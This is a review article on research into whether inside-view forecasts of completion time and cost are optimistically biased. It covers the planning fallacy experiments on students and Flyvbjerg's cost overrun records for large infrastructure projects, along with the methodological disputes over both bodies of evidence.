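# Empirical evidence that inside-view forecasts are optimistically biased

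## What an inside-view forecast is and how its bias is measured

An inside-view forecast is a prediction based on the details of the case at hand, usually made by imagining how the plan will unfold. A student takes the inside view when she expects to finish her thesis in March because she has written two chapters and has three to go. An engineer does the same when he estimates the cost of a railway by adding up the costs of the track, tunnels and stations. An outside-view forecast starts from how similar past cases turned out, such as how long earlier students needed or what earlier railways cost. Since the 1970s, psychologists and project management researchers have argued that inside-view forecasts are optimistically biased, meaning that on average they predict too early a finish or too low a cost.

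That claim involves three questions that need different evidence: whether forecasts err in one direction on average, whether inside-view thinking causes the error, and whether another forecasting method would be more accurate. A long list of late projects is evidence about the first question but can't settle the other two on its own.

### Singular and distributional information

The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that they published as a paper in 1979, they divided a forecaster's knowledge into two kinds. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, and distributional information is knowledge of how outcomes varied across similar cases. For a publisher guessing the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information,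 and the sales of novels in general are distributional information. For a doctor estimating how long a patient will live, the patient's age, health and medical history are singular, and population statistics are distributional.

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information, or evidence about the particular case, even when it is scarce and unreliable. They called the resulting error in planning the planning fallacy and attributed it to an "internal approach" in which the planner focuses on the components of the problem and neglects the distribution of outcomes in similar cases.

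Kahneman and Tversky argue that this produces underestimates, and not just errors in both directions, because many unlikely problems can together have a substantial chance of delaying a project. A building goes up on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather stays normal. If there are ten such problems, independent of one another and each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time, and correctly dismisses each as improbable, therefore makes a schedule that fails about 40% of the time. They say that adding a margin for slippage seldom fixes this, because the planner adjusts from the original figure and stays too close to it.

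They also wrote that anything that makes a case look unique pushes people towards the internal approach, including detailed knowledge of a project and intense involvement in it. The wording of the question also affects which approach people take. An expert asked what a new product will cost to develop is likely to break the total into components, while one asked by what percentage the cost will exceed the budget is more likely to think of how far other products overran.

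Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was an "external approach", in which the forecaster asks how long similar projects usually take instead of trying to foresee how the plan might fail. They wrote that such distributional information does not guarantee accuracy but gives some protection against completely unrealistic predictions, and that hardly any exists for some questions, such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They had not systematically evaluated their proposed correction procedure. Experiments on planning came later, and their own evidence was thin, consisting of the familiar record of scientists and writers who miss their own schedules and a 1970 study of engineers who underestimated the time for power station repairs. They allowed that wishful thinking is sometimes to blame, but noted that the error often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating.

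In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described the "inside view" as anchoring predictions on plans and scenarios.

### The curriculum team

The best-known illustration is a story Kahneman tells about himself in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, an excerpt from one of his books. In the mid-1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook and curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. The team met every Friday, and after about a year it had outlined the syllabus, written a couple of chapters and run some trial lessons. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long the team would need to submit a finished draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

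One member, Seymour Fox, was an expert in curriculum development. Kahneman asked him to recall other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch, and to think of them at the same stage as this team. Fox replied that about 40% of such teams had never finished. Of those that had, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how this team compared in skills and resources, Fox answered that it was slightly below average.

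The team carried on anyway. In the 1993 account, which the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, nobody disputed that the figures were relevant, but the forecast was "quietly dropped from active debate". The team took eight more years to finish the book, and the ministry never used it.

Fox made both forecasts. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg describes the estimate Fox wrote down with the others as the inside view and his answer about the other teams as the outside view. Fox had the same knowledge both times, but a single question moved his estimate from about two years to at least seven.

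Kahneman's explanation of the first estimate closely follows the 1979 theory. The team extrapolated from the chapters it had already written, which were easier than the rest, at a time when its commitment was probably at its peak. Nobody could foresee the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that followed, or the long stretches when little or no work got done. These stretches count towards completion time, the time from the forecast until the task is finished, but not towards working time, the hours people spend on the task. A forecaster can therefore estimate the working time correctly and still get the completion date wrong by years.

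The story is weak evidence. It concerns one team, Fox was speaking from memory, and few people would have heard about it if the team had finished in three years. Kahneman has called the accuracy of the outside-view forecast a fluke that should not count in favor of the method.

### The two parts of the planning fallacy

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, the first thorough experimental test of the theory, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) defined the fallacy as a confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, held "even while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects have run late". The definition requires both an optimistic forecast and knowledge of a worse record. Their example is an academic who carries a full briefcase home on Friday, intending to finish all the work in it, while knowing they have never got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend.

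By this definition, most of the curriculum team did not commit the planning fallacy when they wrote down their estimates. They were too optimistic, but the definition excludes them because they did not know how other teams had fared. Fox did know, although he had not connected that knowledge with the forecast.

*Backward planning*, a journal article on making plans in reverse from the finishing date, likewise separates the planning fallacy from the simpler tendency to underestimate. According to Flyvbjerg's (2012) *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, Lovallo and Kahneman used the term more broadly in 2003, for the general habit of underestimating costs, completion times and risks while overestimating benefits. This broader usage drops the requirement that the planner knew better. A table of budgets and final costs can reveal an optimistic bias, but finding out what the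 forecasters knew about earlier projects requires questioning or observing them.

### Signed error, absolute error and correlation

Whether a set of forecasts is "bad" depends on the measure. Researchers use three, and studies often report only one of them. For n tasks, with f the forecast and a the actual outcome of each:

- Average signed error is Σ(a − f) / n. Early and late misses cancel. A positive result means that tasks ran late on average, and this is the measure of optimistic bias.
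- Average absolute error is Σ|a − f| / n. It ignores the direction of a miss, so nothing cancels.
- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together in a straight line. Adding the same number of days to every forecast leaves it unchanged.

Suppose three tasks take 10, 20 and 30 days. One forecaster predicts 5, 15 and 25 days, and another predicts 20 days for each.

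| | Forecasts of 5, 15, 25 | Forecasts of 20, 20, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (actual minus forecast) | 5, 5, 5 | −10, 0, 10 |
| Average signed error | 5 days | 0 days |
| Average absolute error | 5 days | 6.7 days |
| Correlation with outcomes | 1 | undefined, since the forecasts never vary |

Only the first forecaster is biased, but their forecasts are closer to the truth on average and put the tasks in the correct order. The second forecaster's forecasts don't help anyone decide which task to start early. Adding five days to each of the first forecaster's forecasts would eliminate every error, but no single constant would correct the second forecaster's.

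The second forecaster in effect takes a pure outside view, predicting the class average for every case. The first is like a planner who studies each task and is always somewhat too hopeful. The numbers are invented and could as easily have favored the other forecaster, but they show why proof of bias in inside-view forecasts doesn't establish that a class average would predict better.

In real data too, bias can shrink while the absolute error barely changes. Buehler and colleagues asked students finishing a thesis to forecast when they would be done. Their best guesses were 21.6 days too early on average, and their forecasts assuming everything would go as poorly as possible were 6.9 days too early, but the absolute error stayed at about 23 days. Such comparisons are hard to make across the literature. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) note in *Time Predictions*, a book based on a systematic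 review of the research, that many studies report the bias of time predictions but fewer report their accuracy.

### Overruns without optimistic thinking

A positive signed error can arise without optimistic thinking. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen list ignorance, miscalculation and bad luck among the other possible reasons a forecast proves too low. Planners may also understate a cost on purpose to get a project approved. Two further mechanisms are less obvious, because they can produce overruns even when forecasters are honest, competent and not optimistic.

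One is skew, because the time a task takes can't fall below zero but has almost no upper limit. If a task expected to take 30 hours takes ten times as long, it runs 270 hours over, but if it takes a tenth as long, it finishes only 27 hours early. A delay also makes further delay more likely, because the longer a project runs, the more events could hold it up.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an information technology project with recorded estimates for 443 tasks. More tasks finished under their estimates (215) than over (196), but together the tasks took 3,130 hours against a predicted 2,723, an overrun of 15%. They also cite a study of 4,000 software projects in which the median overrun was around 0% and the mean was 107%. Whether the forecasts in that study appear biased therefore depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

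Skew matters most when people add forecasts together. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a drive to work that most often takes about 30 minutes but averages 40 because traffic is occasionally bad. Over 200 trips, a driver who adds up the most likely times expects to drive for 6,000 minutes but actually drives for about 8,000. Thirty minutes is still a sound estimate of the most likely time, even though roughly 70% of the trips take longer. So even a high share of late finishes doesn't prove optimism unless we know what the forecaster meant by the forecast.

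Often nobody knows what an estimate was meant to represent. The same authors report a study in which software developers estimated a programming task and then explained what their figure meant. For 37% it was the effort needed if no unexpected problem arose, and for 27% the most likely effort. Only 5% had given a figure they thought they had an even chance of meeting, 9% had given a cautious one, and 22% did not know what they had meant. Some of the apparent bias in such data comes from recipients mistaking a best case for an expectation. But a planner who imagines the job going smoothly and reports that time is also doing much what Kahneman and Tversky described as taking the inside view, so the size of the overrun cannot show whether an estimate was a misread best case or a biased forecast.

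The other mechanism is selection. Suppose two projects would each cost 100 and are estimated at 80 and 120, so the estimates are right on average. A client who picks the project that looks cheaper pays 100 against an estimate of 80, an overrun of 25%. The estimate that was too high never enters the records, because nobody builds that project. This effect is called the winner's curse in auctions and competitive bidding. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate it with ten house painters whose time predictions are as likely to be too high as too low. A householder who hires the cheapest competent painter will tend to get one who underestimated the job. The effect grows with the number of bids, the uncertainty of the estimates and the weight the client puts on price.

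A low bid can also be a sign of ignorance or skill. When 35 software companies priced the same project, the 17 that had first taken part in a preliminary study bid about 70% more on average than the less informed companies. In a contest among seven companies, the one with the lowest time prediction, 18% of the median, finished on time, within its predicted hours and with good quality.

Selection can bias the data even without rival bidders. People who foresee how much work it takes to repaint their kitchen cabinets may decide not to do it, while those who underestimate the work go ahead. Records of completed projects therefore overrepresent optimistic estimates. The same may be true of cost data on roads and railways, which cover only the projects somebody chose to build. Experiments with assigned tasks avoid this problem because participants do every task, however long they expected it to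 take.

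## Experiments on people's predictions for their own tasks

The five studies that Buehler and colleagues published in 1994 remain the central experiments on how people forecast their own work. In each, the researchers recorded a person's prediction and then when the person finished, so nobody had to recall an old forecast. The participants were all psychology students, and most of the tasks were school assignments.

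### Late finishes and confident forecasts

In the first study, an interviewer telephoned 37 students in the last semester of an honors thesis course at the University of Waterloo and asked when they would submit their theses. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. The 33 students who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The other four still had not submitted when the records ended two semesters later, so these averages understate the delay. Of all 37 students, 29.7% submitted by the date they had given as their best guess.

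The predictions still had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcomes, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Many students finished within five or ten days of their forecast and almost nobody finished well ahead of it, but a long tail of very late theses pulled up the average.

Skew of this kind can cause late finishes without optimism. But only 48.7% of the students had finished even by the date they gave for the worst case, which nearly all of them should have met regardless of what they meant by a best guess.

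The second study gives better evidence on this point because the students also stated how certain they were of their forecasts. Each of 104 students named a school project and some other task, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, that they intended to finish within a week. On average, they predicted that the school projects would take 5.8 days and the other tasks 5.0, but they took 10.7 and 9.2 days. They were on average 74% certain of finishing the school project by the predicted time, but only 37% did. For the other tasks, the figures were 70% and 43%. Forecasts also correlated less strongly with outcomes than they had for the theses, at 0.36 for school projects and 0.48 for the other tasks.

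Buehler and colleagues used the same study to check whether students gave early dates to make a good impression. They told some students that the study would compare their predictions with their actual finishing times, and told the others only that it was about what students do during the year. Both groups were equally optimistic. This is evidence against the idea that students gave early dates because they thought no one would check. But no student predicted anonymously, so both groups may still have wanted to impress the researchers.

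The delays in this study are probably somewhat inflated. Students asked to name a task they would finish within a week were likely to pick some that they had underestimated, and almost half the projects were unfinished after the week. The students also reported their own finishing times. The thesis study avoids both problems because every student on the course had to write a thesis and the coordinator recorded the dates.

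Students who finished later than they predicted usually still met their deadlines. The 62 students whose school project had an external deadline predicted, on average, that they would finish in 5.9 days. They took an average of 11.0 days, and the deadline was an average of 12.9 days away. About four in five met their deadline. Deadlines correlated strongly with finishing times (0.82) but only weakly with predictions (0.23).

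### What people think about while forecasting

These results show an optimistic bias but not its cause. In the third study, 78 students, each alone with a tape recorder, said aloud whatever came to mind as they predicted when they would finish a school project. They were again too optimistic, though less so. The 70 who finished predicted 6.0 days and took 7.1. They felt 84% certain of their forecasts, but 44% of the whole group met them.

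Among the students whose recordings were audible, 71% of thoughts were plans for the project and 3% were about problems that might arise. Another 7% were about past experience, mostly projects that had gone well, and only 1% of thoughts were about earlier problems. This is close to what Kahneman and Tversky's theory predicts.

The recordings are weaker evidence about what caused the forecasts. Students who met their predictions were not significantly more likely to mention the past than students who missed them, but there were too few mentions for the comparison to reveal much. People also don't voice everything that influences them. Only 15% of the thoughts were about deadlines, yet the predictions correlated with the deadlines at 0.87. In the fourth study, extending the deadline from one week to two raised the average prediction from 3.9 days to 7.9, but only 4% of students wrote that they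 had thought about the deadline.

Buehler and colleagues also asked the students in the third study to explain one occasion when they had finished later than expected and one when a friend had. Independent raters judged the reasons students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to that project than the reasons they gave for a friend's. A student who blames last month's late essay on a broken printer has no reason to allow extra time for the next essay. But the students chose which occasions to describe, and they may have picked ones that really were exceptional.

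### Bringing the past into the forecast

The fourth study tested the theory by changing what people thought about. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students the same computer tutorial, which took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks. The computer logged when each student finished, without the students' knowledge. The researchers assigned the students at random to three groups:

- The controls simply predicted when they would finish.
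- The recall group first reported how long before the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and then predicted with instructions to keep that experience in mind.
- The linking group reported the same history, worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and described a plausible way that this could happen. Only then did they predict.

In the fifth study, 123 other students acted as observers. Each predicted when one of the controls would finish.

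| | Predicted days | Actual days | Average signed error (actual minus predicted) | Average absolute error | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recall group | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Linking group | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers predicting for the controls | 8.5 | 6.8 | −1.7 | 2.7 | 68% |

Remembering the past had almost no effect by itself. When students also linked the past to the task, their forecasts were no longer biased on average, but they were no more accurate. Some students now predicted finish times that were too late, and their errors offset those of students who still predicted times that were too early. Forecasts correlated with outcomes at 0.75 in the linking group and 0.60 in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

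A plain outside view would have produced poor forecasts here. The students recalled that they typically finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies forecasts of 5.7 days for the one-week deadline and 12.7 days for the two-week deadline. They took 4.3 and 9.1 days, so these forecasts would have been about 1.4 and 3.6 days too late on average. The forecasts of the controls, who ignored their history, were only 1.3 days too early. Buehler and colleagues write that students who relied heavily on their memories would have been too pessimistic. They also write that they don't know why the students finished this task so much earlier than usual, and that they have no compelling evidence that people can use such memories to forecast more accurately.

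The study also leaves unclear why the linking exercise worked. The students' predictions did not correlate significantly with their own typical finishing times in any group, and only 12.5% of the linking group mentioned past experience when they listed their thoughts. The exercise also made students imagine a later finish than they would otherwise have planned. Since no group imagined a late finish without reference to the past, Buehler and colleagues could not rule out that any more pessimistic scenario would have had the same effect. The study therefore shows that a change in thinking can remove the bias, which is some support for the inside-view explanation, but not that attention to past cases removed it.

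The observers' results raise a similar problem, because most of their caution came from something other than the record of past cases. All the observers saw the control's own prediction and deadline, and some also saw the control's written thoughts, history with deadlines, or both. Nearly half the observers mentioned the person's history, compared with 2% of the controls. But observers who saw only the thoughts and plans still predicted 8.0 days, which was 1.2 days too late, while those who saw only the history predicted 8.8. The observers were also about four times as likely as the controls to mention problems that might arise, perhaps because they were judging someone else's plan rather than making their own. Their average absolute error was larger than the controls', but the difference was not statistically significant.

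### How well the findings replicate

There appears to be no preregistered direct replication of the 1994 studies, which would repeat the original procedure with hypotheses and analysis publicly fixed before data collection. *Backward planning* reviews studies by other researchers that found optimistic completion forecasts for many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks, but those studies varied the tasks and procedures.

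Friesdorf's psychology dissertation, *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (2020), is a larger follow-up with six studies and 1,747 participants. In her abstract, she counts 322 participants in Studies 1 and 2 and 1,425 in Studies 3 to 6, but the samples she lists for each study add up to 355 and 1,392. Buehler supervised the work, so it is not an independent check.

The basic bias reappeared in Studies 3 to 6, in which people named a project with a deadline in the next few weeks, predicted when they would finish it and reported back after the deadline. Control participants who made a single prediction finished an average of 1.38, 1.29, 0.73 and 0.67 days later than they had predicted, although the last figure fell just short of statistical significance. Two of these studies used American adults recruited online, so the effect is not confined to psychology students.

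The evidence is weaker for the second part of the planning fallacy, knowing that similar tasks usually ran late. In a classroom survey that Buehler and colleagues describe, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. In Friesdorf's first study, students said they had finished 36% late, 39% when predicted and 25% early. In Studies 4 and 5, participants recalled finishing past projects slightly earlier than they had predicted. Many of these people were optimistic without believing that their past projects had usually run late.

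Reminders had little effect on students' predictions for themselves. In Study 1, asking students about their past lateness before they made their predictions, rather than afterwards, made no significant difference. In Study 2, students who read a mock magazine article about the planning fallacy predicted that a typical student would finish a 12-page report in 11.9 days, compared with 10.0 days among those who hadn't read it. Both groups predicted 10.5 days for themselves.

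Friesdorf then tried reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on the outcomes of similar past cases. Participants listed five or six similar projects and recalled how late or early each had been. In the full version, they then saw their own average and were told to use it unless they had better information. She concluded that the procedure reduced optimism in three of the four studies. Across Studies 4 to 6, it moved predicted completion times about three-quarters of a day later and reduced the bias by about half a day.

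The individual results are less tidy than that summary:

- **Study 3.** People who recalled their past lateness relative to their own predictions forecast a later finish than the controls did. Their bias was also smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. A version that used lateness relative to deadlines did not significantly change the predictions.
- **Study 4.** The procedure eliminated the bias, and people finished about half a day earlier than they had predicted. But they also finished their projects about a day earlier than the controls did, which accounts for more than half of the difference in bias. The averages they had recalled gave them no reason to predict later, since they remembered beating their past predictions.
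- **Study 5.** A programming error lost the predictions of two of the four groups that used the procedure, including the group that used the full version. The remaining two groups gave only weak and inconsistent evidence of an effect.
- **Study 6.** All four versions led to later predictions than those of controls who predicted once. The forecasts then overshot, and people finished 0.42 days earlier than predicted on average. People who simply predicted twice, without recalling any projects, did not differ significantly in bias from those who used the procedure.

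Participants in these studies reported all the finishing dates themselves. In Study 3, 30 participants had no finishing date. The slider started on the day of the deadline and may have failed to record the answers of people who had finished that day. Friesdorf analyzed the data with and without counting these 30 as having finished on the day of the deadline.

Her results also show the same difference between bias and accuracy as the 1994 experiments. The procedure did not consistently strengthen the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and in Study 6 the correlation was only 0.09 in the group that used the full version. Friesdorf suggests that people may make a crude adjustment towards a later date instead of working out what their own record implies. That could still help someone who is chronically late, but it would not help them predict which of their projects will be late.

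### Working time and short tasks

The bias in these experiments is in people's predictions of when they would finish a task. The tutorial in the fourth study took about an hour, so the controls' error of 1.3 days came mostly from misjudging when they would get round to it. *Backward planning* notes that forecasts of completion time seem more prone to optimism than forecasts of working time, because of interruptions, competing activities and procrastination.

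For very short tasks, the error can reverse. According to Friesdorf, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie found that people tend to overestimate how long a task will take if it lasts a few minutes or less, and to underestimate longer ones. A general tendency to imagine things going well alone would not produce this pattern. However, the longer tasks in that line of research could be as short as 5 to 15 minutes of continuous work, while the school assignments stretched over days. The two sets of results also concern different quantities.

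### Forgetting how long things took

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie also offered a rival explanation in 2005. They argued that people do consult the past when they forecast, but remember long tasks as having taken less time than they did, so their forecasts are too short. Kahneman and Tversky's theory implies that people should pay more attention to what they already know about similar cases. If memory is at fault, that won't help much, and people need written records of how long past tasks took.

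The 1994 tutorial study does not fit the memory account easily. Students remembered usually finishing past assignments later than they went on to finish the tutorial, yet they predicted they would finish the tutorial earlier than they did. But nobody had records of the past assignments, so the students may have misremembered them, or the tutorial may have been easier to fit in.

Friesdorf found no substantial memory bias among people who used reference class forecasting, since the lateness they recalled was mostly similar to their lateness on the new project. The results for her controls are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. In Study 5, the controls, who predicted only once, recalled finishing past projects 0.89 days earlier than predicted, but those who reported back finished the new project 0.73 days late. Faulty memory would explain the mismatch, but so would the order of the questions.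 The controls described their past projects just after making an optimistic forecast, and Friesdorf suggests that making a forecast may change what people recall. On either explanation, a reference class assembled from memory is a weaker basis for a forecast than one built from records. Friesdorf also cautions that the new project may not have been comparable with the old ones, and that firm conclusions would require detailed records of past projects.

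### Incentives and the wish to finish early

*An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* proposes a motive for predicting an early finish, which neglect of the past and faulty memory do not provide. In its theory, people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. The theory implies that financial incentives should change forecasts. The paper reports that they did in earlier experiments, where paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy and paying them to finish quickly made it worse.

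This evidence is compatible with an inside-view cause. Buehler and colleagues suggested that wanting to be accurate may lead people to look at past cases, while wanting to finish soon leads them to concentrate on their plans. But the evidence also means that the size of the bias in an experiment partly reflects the consequences of a wrong forecast. The students with the computer tutorial faced no penalty for missing their own prediction as long as they met the deadline, whereas someone whose thesis is months late can lose a job.

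Predicting an early finish may also affect when people finish. Friesdorf describes a 2010 study by Buehler, Peetz and Griffin in which optimistic predictions led people to finish sooner when they could complete the task in one session. When the task required many steps at different times and places, people who predicted an early finish started earlier, but there was no evidence that they finished earlier.

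## Cost records of large projects

The students in these experiments forecast small tasks of their own. Records of large projects show whether professionals also err in one direction, because officials usually write down a cost estimate before approving a project and accountants record the final cost. A cost overrun is the actual cost minus the estimated cost, expressed as a percentage of the estimate.

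### The 2002 transport study

The most influential study of such records is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002). They compared estimated and actual construction costs, adjusted for inflation, for 258 transport projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion. They used the estimate made at the time of the decision to build or, if none survived from that date, the closest one available, which was usually later.

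Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. The 58 rail projects overran by 45% on average, the 33 bridges and tunnels by 34%, and the 167 roads by 20%. Overruns also varied widely among projects of the same type. For bridges and tunnels, the standard deviation was 62 percentage points, almost twice their average overrun.

Overruns did not shrink significantly over the 70 years. The year of the decision to build was known for only 111 projects, and their overruns varied so much that a modest improvement could have gone undetected. A second test, using the year of completion for 246 projects, also showed no significant trend.

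### Larger datasets

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, expanded the data to 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, of which 1,603 have cost data. The average cost overrun was 39%, and none of the eight project types cost less than estimated on average. Forecasts of benefits were also too high, but much less consistently. Railways carried 34% fewer passengers than forecast, while the average shortfall for roads was only 4%.

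The newest version of the dataset covers 11,011 public and private projects of 23 types. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) used it in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* to argue that projects assembled from identical units, such as solar farms, are less risky than custom-built ones.

| Average cost overrun | 2002 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 40% | 39% |
| Bridges | 34% (with tunnels) | 32% | 26% |
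| Tunnels | 34% (with bridges) | 36% | 36% |
| Roads | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| Dams | – | 96% | 75% (hydroelectric only) |
| Information technology | – | – | 73% |
| Solar power | – | – | 1% |

The 2021 figure for dams comes from Flyvbjerg and Bester's table; their text gives 85%. The three columns are not independent evidence, because each dataset builds on the one before. Between 2021 and 2026, the number of roads grew from 869 to 2,086 and their average overrun fell from 24% to 15%. If all the earlier roads stayed in the data, the added ones overran by about 9% on average.

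In the 2026 data, only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects (51%) cost more than estimated, well below the 86% figure. Nearly half of the projects were in information technology. The average overrun for these was 73%, but this comes largely from a minority of extreme cases, as only 18% of them overran by more than 50%.

Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects in 2003 and found smaller average overruns, of 30 to 40%, with 60 to 80% of projects exceeding their estimated effort or schedule. These figures are hard to compare with the 2026 dataset because they come largely from what people in software companies told researchers, while the dataset excludes questionnaires and interviews.

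The Olympic Games have some of the largest cost overruns. *Do projects learn across space and time?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2026) covers the 23 of the 34 Games held from 1960 to 2024 that had usable data. All 23 cost more than the host city had estimated in its bid, by an average of 159% after adjusting for inflation. The overruns ranged from 2% for Beijing 2008 and PyeongChang 2018 to 720% for Montreal 1976. Without Montreal, the average would be about 134%. The 2% figures may reflect how the organizers reported costs.

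Ansar and colleagues found no sustained decline in overruns over the 64 years. But there were few Games, the results varied greatly, and there were no data for any Summer Games between 1976 and 1992, so only a large improvement would have been visible. A bid is also an unusual forecast, because a city submits it to win a contest.

### Why the baseline matters

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate serves as the baseline. Suppose a government approves a railway at an estimated cost of 100, signs contracts for 125 and finally pays 145. The overrun is 45% measured from the approval estimate and 16% (20 divided by 125) measured from the contracts. Both figures are correct, but only the first shows how well the government knew the cost when it decided to build, because the second measures how well the builders kept to the agreed price.

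Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the estimates available at the decision to build because they wanted to know whether decision makers had accurate information. Project promoters object that early estimates are necessarily rough and the design often changes afterwards. The builders of the Los Angeles Blue Line, for instance, added safer level crossings, better sidewalks and new fences at substantial cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in their 2002 study that estimates that were merely rough should be too high about as often as too low, and that promoters often leave out foreseeable safety and environmental costs to make a project look cheap.

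The choice of baseline can also hide an overrun. Flyvbjerg (2018) writes in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* that the organizers of the London 2012 Olympics replaced their original budget with a later one, which made a large overrun look like a saving.

### From lying to optimism

In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying was the best explanation for the cost overruns. They argued that honest technical mistakes would scatter around zero and become smaller as methods improved. They also considered "appraisal optimism", the idea that forecasters sincerely expect too much, but rejected it as a primary cause because a whole profession would not keep making the same mistake for 70 years. They thought deliberate understatement fitted better because a low estimate helps a project win approval and forecasters seldom suffer for being wrong. They said they had not provided final proof.

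Their most direct support came from the planning scholar Martin Wachs's interviews with officials, consultants and planners who had worked on public transport in the United States. One planner admitted to repeatedly lowering the cost figures and raising the passenger figures to satisfy a local politician who wanted federal money. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009) attributed overruns partly to optimism bias, an unintended tendency to expect too much, and partly to strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate understating of costs or overstating of benefits. They traced optimism bias to the inside view, including the inadequate safety margins that Kahneman and Tversky had described. Strategic misrepresentation comes from conflicting interests. For example, a city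 that wants state money for a tunnel knows more about the likely cost than the state does and has a reason to understate it.

Flyvbjerg and Bester moved the emphasis further towards optimism. They describe the head of an infrastructure company who blamed a railway's overrun on delays, difficult geology and rising prices. They told him that the root cause was optimism about all three, unless he had deliberately misrepresented them, and that the problem was behavioral in either case.

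This change did not come from cost records that could distinguish optimism from lying. The larger datasets contain the same kinds of figures as the first one, and these fit either explanation. The 2002 argument against optimism has also weakened. Ansar and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement at the Olympics to each host city setting up a new organization that disbands after the Games, so that much of its knowledge is lost. If that is right, forecasters can repeat an error for decades without lying.

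### What the records leave out

Cost records contain estimates and outcomes, but not the reasoning behind the estimates. Three planners could each submit an estimate of 100 for a road that ends up costing 140. The first may have expected 100, the second may have expected 140 but written down 100, and the third may have meant 100 as the cost if nothing went wrong. The record would show a 40% overrun in all three cases, but only the first planner's forecast was clearly biased.

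The Sydney Opera House, whose cost overrun is the most famous in the literature, had a published budget of 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, about 1,400% over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote Kim Utzon, the architect's son, as saying that politicians published a budget about an eighth of the real one to win approval. He put the real overrun at about 100% and attributed the rest to politics. If he is right, most of the overrun came from deliberately understating the budget rather than from forecasting error.

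Interviews with planners give some evidence of what forecasters privately expected, and this evidence points mostly to misrepresentation. In a 2004 study by Flyvbjerg and others, one planner said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to tell politicians, because a high figure reduces the chance of national funding. Such a planner has made a realistic forecast and concealed it. The argument that the inside view causes cost underestimates in large projects therefore relies mainly on an analogy with experiments such as those on students.

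### Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's critique

The sharpest criticism of the 2002 study came from two construction researchers, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018). Their paper, *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called the study's conclusions "akin to being fake news" and the choice between error and lying a false dichotomy. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied at length in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, and a shorter reply followed in 2019. The two sides have four substantive disagreements.

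Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and that the contract budget is a better baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the contract budget is right for judging contractors but cannot show whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. Their answer is sound, but it also means that the 28% average is not a measure of how badly builders control costs.

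The critics said that the 258 projects did not represent transport projects in general, that the sample should have had at least 383 projects, and that the researchers had cherry-picked their data. The reply said that the 2002 study had called the sample unrepresentative and had included every project with valid and reliable data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues believe the sample understates overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of failed projects have reason to withhold theirs. As evidence, the 2002 study cited Swedish road projects from the national auditor, which had larger cost overruns than the other roads.

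The reply is right that a sample need not grow with the population it comes from. But it also treats statistical significance as proof that the sample was large enough, and significance can't correct for nonrandom sampling. The records could also overstate overruns if auditors mostly investigate projects in trouble. Outsiders can't easily check this because many organizations that supplied data insisted on confidentiality.

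Overrun rates in Australian data vary widely with the choice of projects. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which found that most projects came in close to their announced costs. In its main dataset of 542 projects, 34% overran. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that the institute had removed 56 projects with large overruns and had assumed no early overrun where data were missing. In the institute's smaller set of 51 projects, which its staff had collected by hand, 65% overran. An earlier study by Love found overruns in 55 of 58 projects, or 95%, even though he measured from the contract, which leaves out any earlier overrun. Flyvbjerg and Bester write that the 2018 and 2019 replies describe similar faults in other studies, such as mixing incompatible baselines and dropping extreme cases, and that they excluded such data from their own sample.

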